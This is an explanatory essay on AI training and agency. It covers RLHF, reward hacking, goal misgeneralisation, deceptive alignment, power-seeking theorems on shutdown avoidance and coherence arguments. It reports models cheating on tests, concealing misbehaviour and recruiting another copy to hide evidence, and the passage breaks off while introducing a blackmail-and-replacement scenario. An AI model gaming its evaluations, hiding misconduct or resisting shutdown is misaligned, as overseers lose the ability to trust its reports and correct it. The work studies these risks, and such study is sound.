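The Bradley–Terry model from 1952 can convert the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because only the gap matters.

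To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to minimize the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, this penalty is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the penalty is about 2.13, so mistakes change the parameters much more during training.

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards those that score well. The language model is now the policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training aims to maximise

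average reward − β × D

where D measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones (the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how much the movement costs.

The choice of β can determine what the system does. Suppose the starting model gives a correct but tentative answer 90% of the time and a confident wrong answer 10% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the confident one a point higher. The policy that maximises the expression above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises from 10% to about 23%. With β = 0.2, it rises to about 94%. A large β limits the damage from a bad reward model and the benefit from a good one equally.

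Lambert illustrates the effect of this and other late training stages with a prompt asking who was president of the United States in 2006. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text gave the name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3, which had gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences. Such a change can require fairly little human judgement. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, had a reward model trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

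RLHF is described in terms taken from research on agents, but it leaves out much of the agent model. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, a whole response counts as one action, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Since there is only one step, there is usually no discounting. Some newer training is closer to the textbook model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Developers of coding agents have also greatly scaled up their reinforcement learning.

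### When the score is wrong

The ticket agent was an invented example of specification gaming. A well-known early case in a real system dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. It did not finish the race, but it got more points than people usually got by racing.

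*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy reward that training uses. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected true return. The count of closed tickets is hackable because the ticket agent scores best by solving none of them.

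A reward model is a proxy too, and its mistakes are easy to find. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs consisting of a good response and one written to exploit a weakness in the scoring. On average, the models scored the good response higher in between 67.5% and 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did poorly in at least one category. In hedge stripping, which means removing words like "probably", one model picked the good response only 21% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse in most categories than some with 3 billion, so size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Ordinary training would contain fewer of these deliberate attacks, but a policy under training has millions of chances to find the same weaknesses by accident.

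When a program checks answers in place of human judgement, the weakness moves to the program and the computer it runs on. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard, unfamiliar programming problems in an environment hardened against cheating. Nearly every model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix. Others recovered deleted material from the internal storage of git, the software that keeps the history, or searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the project's code or the hidden tests. The study did not include OpenAI's GPT models because they were incompatible with its software.

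Other tests have produced much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave models tools and multi-step tasks, recorded exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reinforcement-learning version of the reasoning model R1, and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. The two Claude models still completed 86% and 89% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to make a task achievable by changing its constraints, especially in the harder versions. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the gap between the two studies, since a model has less to gain from an exploit when it can solve the problem honestly.

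Cheating has also become common enough to spoil measurements of ability. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

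| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

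An evaluation does not change a model's parameters, so the model gained no reward from cheating on it. Either the behaviour was left over from training, or the model took passing the tests to be what the task required. *Coding or Cheating?* suggests the first explanation for its results, that models trained in environments that leaked the answer learned to look for leaks and kept looking after the leaks were gone. This is plausible, but the study observed finished models, so it has no direct evidence of how the habit formed.

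It matters whether such habits spread, because a generally dishonest model is much more dangerous than one that only exploits badly written tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four kinds of exploitable flaw in 21 text-based games. How often a model exploited the flaws in one setting did not predict how often it would in another, even when the flaws were of the same kind, which is evidence against a single underlying urge to cheat. On the other hand, METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI's own incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Finding both behaviours in one model does not show that learning to cheat caused the concealment.

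METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if the next model appeared much better behaved. Developers who penalise the cheating they detect are using another proxy, and a model can score well on that proxy by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better.

### When the score is right and the goal is wrong

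A system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward accurately describes what its designers want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns to pursue something else that happened to coincide with the reward in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, but the two should be distinguished because they need different fixes. When a system games its specification, it gets a high reward for bad behaviour, so the reward needs to be fixed. Even a perfect reward function would not prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which the system gets a low reward once conditions change.

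*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic demonstration. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Once the network was good at the game, they moved the coin to random places. The network still dodged enemies and jumped gaps, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

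Some agents touch the coin by accident because it is in their path. To account for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agent hit the real coin slightly more often than that, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

The goals "go to the right" and "go to the wall" would produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so the researchers made the end wall permeable to tell them apart. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training run on one reward had therefore produced two wrong targets, moving right for the part of the network that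 chooses actions and reaching the wall for the critic.

The agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere even when the training coins were scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin without new reward information, though it could keep learning in the changed levels.

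These repairs worked because the researchers knew which coincidence to break. Knowing this is harder in a richer task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not specify whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and a designer who had not thought of gems could not have known about this ambiguity.

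An agent can also learn to pursue a step toward the reward as a goal in itself, and keep pursuing it when it no longer helps. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. An agent has to find a key before it can open a chest, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that goals like collecting keys are easier to learn because the agent achieves them more often.

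### The hypothesis of learned optimisation

"Goal" in these experiments describes behaviour. A network that always presses the right arrow unless something is in the way would behave much like the CoinRun agent, even if nothing inside it represented the end of the level. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had earlier asked, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, what would follow if a network did represent a goal internally.

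"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes what a system was optimised to do, which it calls the system's purpose, from what the system optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. AlphaZero qualifies because it runs a tree search, which its builders wrote. The hypothesis of learned optimisation is that training could produce a network that runs such a search even though nobody wrote one, because searching is a good way to solve the task.

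Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word they take as the opposite of "meta". The training process has a base objective, such as the expected return, and the network has a mesa-objective, which its own search uses. The outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what people want, and the inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same rewards in training whether its objective was "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that has learned the second objective will use its skill to reach the red objects.

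Experiments in CoinRun later confirmed that an agent's behaviour can diverge from the intended goal in this way, but not that search is the reason. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can happen without learned optimisation, and that their experiments do not demonstrate such optimisation. As with the reflex and planning taxis, the difference between a network that searches and one that doesn't would be clearest in unfamiliar situations, where the searching network could find a new route to the wrong objective, including one that nobody tested for.

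The worst case Hubinger and colleagues consider is what they call deceptive alignment, in which the network understands the base objective but scores well on it only as a means of reaching some other objective later. Its behaviour in training would then be no guide to its behaviour afterwards. METR's worry about a suspiciously well-behaved successor to GPT-5.6 Sol is a practical version of this concern.

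Hubinger and colleagues cite humans as evidence that learned optimisation is possible, since evolution selected people for passing on their genes but people use contraception. They admit that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. They also mention research in which neural networks learned optimisation procedures, although optimisation was the task those networks were trained on. They concede that the conditions under which learned optimisation arises are poorly understood, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have coherent goals. The hypothesis describes a way training could go wrong, but is of little help in estimating how often this happens.

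### Does the agent want the reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that even a sufficiently intelligent agent need not end up wanting reward itself just because training selects for reward. An agent that did want reward would do its job only while that was the best way to get a high score, and might seize control of the scoring if it could.

The essay is mainly about methods that use reward to adjust a policy directly, as in the thermostat example. Turner argues that in these methods, all reward does is make some behaviour more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the presses do not strengthen thoughts about it. If the robot later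 works out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to want to press it. It might even avoid pressing it, since that would make the robot care less about rubbish.

One reply is that training selects for agents with high reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, so if the robot always works in a room with blue walls, one could just as well predict that it will want blue walls. Turner also denies that the mathematical proofs help. Some reinforcement learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a real robot.

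In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work with clips, agreed that a trained policy probably doesn't purely optimise anything. But he argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever will earn reward should outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. The two policies score equally only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which almost never happens. Lukas Finnveden applied this to human feedback, where a model could nearly always do slightly better by working out which response people will rate highest. An interest in ratings, unlike an interest in the colour of the walls, increases reward every time the ratings and the task diverge.

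Steve Byrnes, another commenter, took a position between the two and preferred to say that an agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. An agent that already cares about the task might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. Penalties such as the one for drifting from the starting model can also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Others objected to the claim's scope. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the view of gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. A chess program that plans its moves by predicting reward is hard to describe any other way.

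Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the learned-optimisation paper, thought its distinction between the two objectives already contained Turner's main point. Turner replied that the paper still called the reward function an objective, which encourages the mistake. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects how designers should think about rewards. Turner concludes that they should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what habits each reward will build. On Christiano's view, a capable system will learn to exploit the flaws in a reward, so those flaws deserve as much attention as ever.

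The recent cheating fits either account. Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether it reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. A coding model that hunts for hidden tests might be seeking a high score, or it might have a habit of making tests pass, which merely accompanied reward. Continuing to hunt where no leak exists looks more like habit, but looking takes little effort, so a system that wanted a high score would probably look too. One of Turner's premises is also weaker for language models. The robot had never thought about reward when its training began, but a language model has already read about rewards, tests and scores, so it may already have thoughts about them that training can strengthen. The essay says that Turner had not yet analysed this case.

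### What acting over many steps adds

Much of this also applies to systems that are not agents. If every door in a set of training photographs is red, an image classifier may learn to label red things as doors. Correct labels do not prevent this, just as the correct reward did not prevent the CoinRun agent from running past the coin. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. A classifier can also do well on a faulty measure, and a chatbot that answers once and stops can learn to flatter whoever rates it. Neither the classifier nor the chatbot needs a world model, a plan or anything people would ordinarily call a goal to fail in these ways.

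In a classifier, though, it is hard to tell how much of an error comes from a lack of ability and how much from a wrong aim. The CoinRun agent made the difference visible because it performed hundreds of actions competently on the way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues think a wrong aim is the more dangerous failure. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but a competent one can reach states that an incompetent one never would. For instance, an agent that pursues red things will cross the maze, go round obstacles and try again if blocked.

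An agent can also affect what it is scored on. A model that sees a programming problem and returns one answer can guess what the tests will accept, but it cannot search the file system for them. GPT-5.6 Sol could use one submission to learn about the tests and a later one to exploit what it had learned. This requires several steps and permission to run code, but not a settled desire for reward.

A system that is not an agent can have a flaw that an agent then exploits. A reward model only scores text, and the failures in *HARVE* are ordinary cases of learning the wrong rule from examples. On a fixed set of responses, each of the reward model's errors would be one wrong score among many. During training, however, the policy keeps producing new responses and shifting towards those that score well, so even a rare error can shape most of what the finished model does.

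## Planning: how an agent chooses means to its goal

Planning is how an agent chooses steps toward its goal. Even if the ticket agent really aims to solve customers' problems, it still has to work out whether a refund, a question or a new password would solve a particular customer's problem. Planning worries safety researchers more than most abilities do, because a planner can come up with steps that nobody trained it or told it to take.

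### One round of planning

Suppose a customer writes that the company has charged her twice. A planning agent proposes responses, uses its world model to predict the outcome of each, scores the predicted outcomes against its goal, and carries out the response with the best score.

Say it considers two responses. It could refund her at once, or it could check the payment record and refund her only if she is right. Its goal gives 10 points for settling a claim correctly, −20 for refunding someone who was owed nothing, and −1 for the delay of checking. If the world model puts the chance that her claim is true at 70%, an immediate refund has an expected score of

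0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Checking first scores 10 − 1 = 9, since the record settles the matter either way, so the agent checks.

An agent can have the same goal but a different world model. If it thinks 99% of such claims are true, it expects 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 points from an immediate refund, so it pays without checking. Someone who saw only the hasty refund could not tell whether the agent cared too little about the company's money or trusted customers too much.

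With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans, so a planner must choose which ones to examine. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide this choice. Many agents also replan after every observation, because predictions about the distant future tend to be wrong.

The list of proposals matters as much as the scoring, since an agent cannot choose a plan it never considers. Engineers can therefore restrict the ticket agent's plans by giving it only three commands. If they let it run any command on the company's computers, the possible plans include many that no designer thought about, and only the scoring step can keep the agent from choosing a bad one.

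### Search programs and written reasoning

In AlphaZero, these steps are distinct parts of a program. Anyone with access to the program can list the positions it examined and check that it played the move its search ranked highest.

A language model can instead plan in writing. Before acting, it generates text like what a person might write when thinking a problem through. For example, it might write that the customer may be mistaken and a wrong refund is hard to recover, so it should check the record first. A single network proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them, all by generating text piece by piece. It may compare three options where AlphaZero would examine thousands, and it has no exact rules for how customers behave. But it can plan about anything it can describe, including the people who run it.

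A language model's plans also determine its actions less strictly than AlphaZero's do. AlphaZero's code makes it play the move its search favours, but no code makes a language model act on its written conclusion. The model usually does act as it wrote, but it might have been going to take that action from the start and produced reasons to match. Written reasoning is useful evidence of a plan, and sometimes the best available, but it is not a record of how the network reached its decision.

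Some planning may leave no written trace. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which networks trained without a built-in model of their surroundings seem to have learned one anyway, and perhaps learned to plan with it. This raises the question of whether a capable agent needs a world model.

### The world-model theorem

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that keeps looking and reacting does not need an internal representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals does need one.

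Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is the formal model's function p without the reward. They had to define the term first because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and various predictors, and one can view even a plain policy as implicitly containing a model.

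The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the state fully and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. It receives a goal as an input and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action.

Its goals consist of sub-goals to achieve in order, possibly with alternatives. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to carry out a series of repairs on a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ is a maximum failure rate relative to the best. Anyone who can query such an agent can then recover an estimate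 of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An agent that handles longer goals must contain a more accurate model. For an event with a true probability of 50% and an agent with a δ of 10%, the error is at most about 24 percentage points at depth 11, 11 at depth 51 and 3 at depth 501.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with some unknown probability, then shut it and try again. Before touching the door, the robot must press a red or blue button. It then pushes the door 100 times, and succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result, so it chooses blue when k is small and red when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, the door opens about 70% of the time, and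 whoever offers the bets can learn this from the robot's choices alone.

Richens and colleagues also ran a test in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agent did not meet the theorem's conditions, because at every depth there were some goals it failed at completely. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem predicts.

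*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the two most restrictive conditions, extending the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half because a robot in the door example could pick a button by tossing a fair coin. It would succeed half the time whatever k was, so it would reach at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about doors.

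The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events, which may matter most for safety.

Richens and colleagues say they proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table would also meet the theorem's conditions if the table covered enough goals. So the theorem supports one component of the standard picture of an agent, but gives little evidence for or against the hypothesis that training produces learned optimisation. The theorem also doesn't cover environments with permanent shutdown, which safety researchers care about a great deal. It assumes that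 every state can lead to every other, and an agent that is switched off for good cannot return to its earlier states.

### Means that serve many goals

An automated taxi needs charge in its battery whatever address a passenger gives it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that some means are similarly useful for so many different goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence. The usual list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

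On this argument, an agent may seek survival and power because they help it reach its goal, even if it does not fear death or enjoy power. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including its people, into computing equipment because more computing would help with the proof. Much of the concern about AI systems taking power, including Carlsmith's argument, relies on some version of this reasoning.

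For example, say an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or avoid it and choose its favorite of three others. The agent's goal is unknown, so the value it places on each outcome is modeled as an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best for the agent. Since three of the four require avoiding shutdown, there is a 3/4 probability that the agent does better by avoiding it. If avoiding shutdown gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, the probability would be 99%.

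Most agents favour survival here only because it leaves more options open than shutdown does. If shutdown led to three outcomes and staying on led to one, then by the same reasoning most agents would seek shutdown.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in state s, they take the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

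Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the highest expected return from s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect, and the factor in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of three others and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

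The small case assumes that goals are drawn at random, which is unrealistic. The theorems avoid this assumption by counting the ways to assign a fixed set of rewards to the outcomes. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these assignments and another outcome gets it in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is best in three quarters of them.

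This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. Their general result is slightly weaker than the example suggests. Whatever rewards one starts from, the count for the side with more options is at least as high as the count for the other side, and under a further condition it is strictly higher for at least some starting rewards.

The shutdown result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. The paper models shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because the rest of the environment usually offers more states, or repeating cycles of states, that they can stay in. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Staying alive is therefore best under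 most ways of rewarding the game's states, including many unrelated to its normal score.

This requires patience, because at γ = 0 a path that opens up many later options has no advantage. The same mathematics can lead to harmless caution. Turner and colleagues expect an optimal robot crossing a room to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave fewer options.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments with suitable symmetries, and that few real systems are optimal. The claim that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture, and the researchers had no formal account of when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

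### Objections to the theorems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, responds to Turner's theorem by pointing out that developers choose rewards for a reason. In the small case, if designers gave the highest reward to shutting down on request, the agent would shut down, no matter how many shuffles of those rewards would make it do otherwise. The danger of most arbitrary reward functions shows only that designers should use some judgement when choosing one, which they already intended to do.

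Turner and colleagues had anticipated the objection, and replied that it may be hard to specify a reward without bad incentives. Thorstad answers that they must argue for this rather than assume it. The experiments on goal misgeneralisation support each side a little. The CoinRun agent learned a goal that its designers had not chosen, but that goal had coincided with reward in training and was not picked from all possible goals. Explaining such errors requires a theory of how training goes wrong, which counting shuffles does not provide.

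The count also depends on what one treats as a separate outcome. Suppose the three outcomes behind avoiding shutdown are finishing a job in a red, a blue or a green room. If colour doesn't matter to the agent's goal, these are one outcome, and the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Dividing shutdown into "off with the lights on" and "off with the lights off" would lower it again. A running system seems able to bring about more differences than a switched-off one under almost any sensible description of the world, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. But for a goal such as "the building is quiet tonight", the relevant differences may not favour staying on.

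The restriction to optimal agents has proved easier to relax. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that similar tendencies hold for many ways of making decisions, provided that they are retargetable, meaning that changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), learned policies should tend to seek power, for most settings of the reward, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. In the debate over reward as a target, Turner and Christiano disagreed about whether learned policies do optimise that reward.

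Even if all of this succeeded, it would not establish that AI agents would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad separates Bostrom's claim that certain means would help with many goals from his claim that agents with those goals would pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which theorems about keeping options open do not establish.

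Agents with a single crude goal are easy to model, and are also the least likely to have reasons like Thorstad's for holding back. But many people who have such reasons still seek a lot of power, and a system far more capable than people could do serious damage well short of the extreme case. So the objection shows that the theorems don't prove catastrophe, but it is a weaker reason for reassurance.

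Philosophers have also challenged parts of the list of shared means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow drew desires at random and asked which choices rational agents would favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Thorstad's summary adds a bias towards keeping options open and describes the list as limited to these few biases, which do not include acquiring resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality about means requires an agent to preserve its goals. The two results may be compatible, since an agent can tend to preserve its goals without being required to, but they show that "an agent will protect its goal" does not follow simply from its having one.

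Others have questioned what it takes for power to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* does so for two standard accounts of promotion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument about existential risk. A narrower claim withstands these criticisms and is still useful. If a system plans over a long period, cares about outcomes, and gains nothing from shutdown, its designers should expect it to have a reason to avoid shutdown unless they have given it a better reason to accept shutdown.

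### Does a planner need one utility function?

Much of this account of planning assumes that an agent ranks outcomes on one consistent scale. Safety researchers have often defended this assumption with coherence arguments. According to these arguments, a competent agent must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because otherwise it would needlessly give up things it values.

The standard illustration is a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses pizza as an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Preferring one topping to another is not irrational. But suppose an agent prefers pineapple to onion, mushroom to pineapple, and onion to mushroom, and will pay a cent for each trade up. Starting with an onion pizza, it pays one cent for pineapple, another for mushroom and a third for onion. It now has the pizza it started with and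 three cents less, and it is willing to repeat the trades. No utility function can describe these preferences, because onion would need a higher number than itself.

The general claim drawn from such cases is that an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another one available to it. On this argument, sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such strategies and will therefore act like expected-utility maximisers. Many writers went on to infer that these agents would pursue goals, seek power and resist correction.

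In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed that last inference. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs it, his argument is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function cannot be enough to make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour.

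The pizza trader can also count as coherent, if what it values is the experience of trading in circles. Most people would find this a silly description of the trader because they assume that it cares about which pizza it ends up with. Coherence does constrain an agent if we also assume that it cares about outcomes and not about the path to them. But the constraint then comes mostly from this added assumption, which needs support of its own. Training might provide that support, since developers often reward a model for a finished proof or a passed test, however it got there. This would be a reason to expect planners that pursue outcomes, but it comes from how people build AI rather than from decision theory.

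Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked: coherence could create a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour even if it doesn't entail it. An agent that notices it keeps losing cents has a reason, by its own standards, to make its preferences consistent. The strength of this pressure would depend on how often an agent's inconsistencies lead to losses it could notice, and a chatbot that never trades anything may be under very little.

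The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the argument's opening premise in the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*. The most commonly cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not involve losses or exploitation. Linking violations of the axioms to losing money requires separate money-pump arguments, which rest on their own assumptions.

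Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. For example, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

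Such an agent also seems vulnerable to a money pump, but it can protect itself by following a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer these to the album, so it may trade them for the album. Without the rule, it may then trade the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and end up a dollar poorer. Its preferences don't require it to make both trades, however. With the rule, it refuses the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and dollar it gave up, and keeps the album.

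Thornley shows that this rule blocks every money pump against completeness. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as those preferences aren't circular and the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. The known money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they no longer work either.

Thornley allows that an agent that doesn't know which trades are coming might still lose a little money, though one could blame its ignorance rather than its preferences. The title depends on a strict reading of "theorem", and a defender of coherence arguments could settle for a less formal argument. But the example shows that a system can plan competently without ranking every pair of outcomes. A designer may therefore have more choice about an agent's preferences than the idea of a single utility function suggests.

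### The agentic misalignment experiments

Experiments can test whether real systems adopt harmful means when a plan calls for them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a set of such experiments as *Agentic Misalignment*. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company, usually with a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, a model reads in some emails that an executive is about to replace it, and in others that the same executive is having an affair. The model can send emails without anyone's approval.

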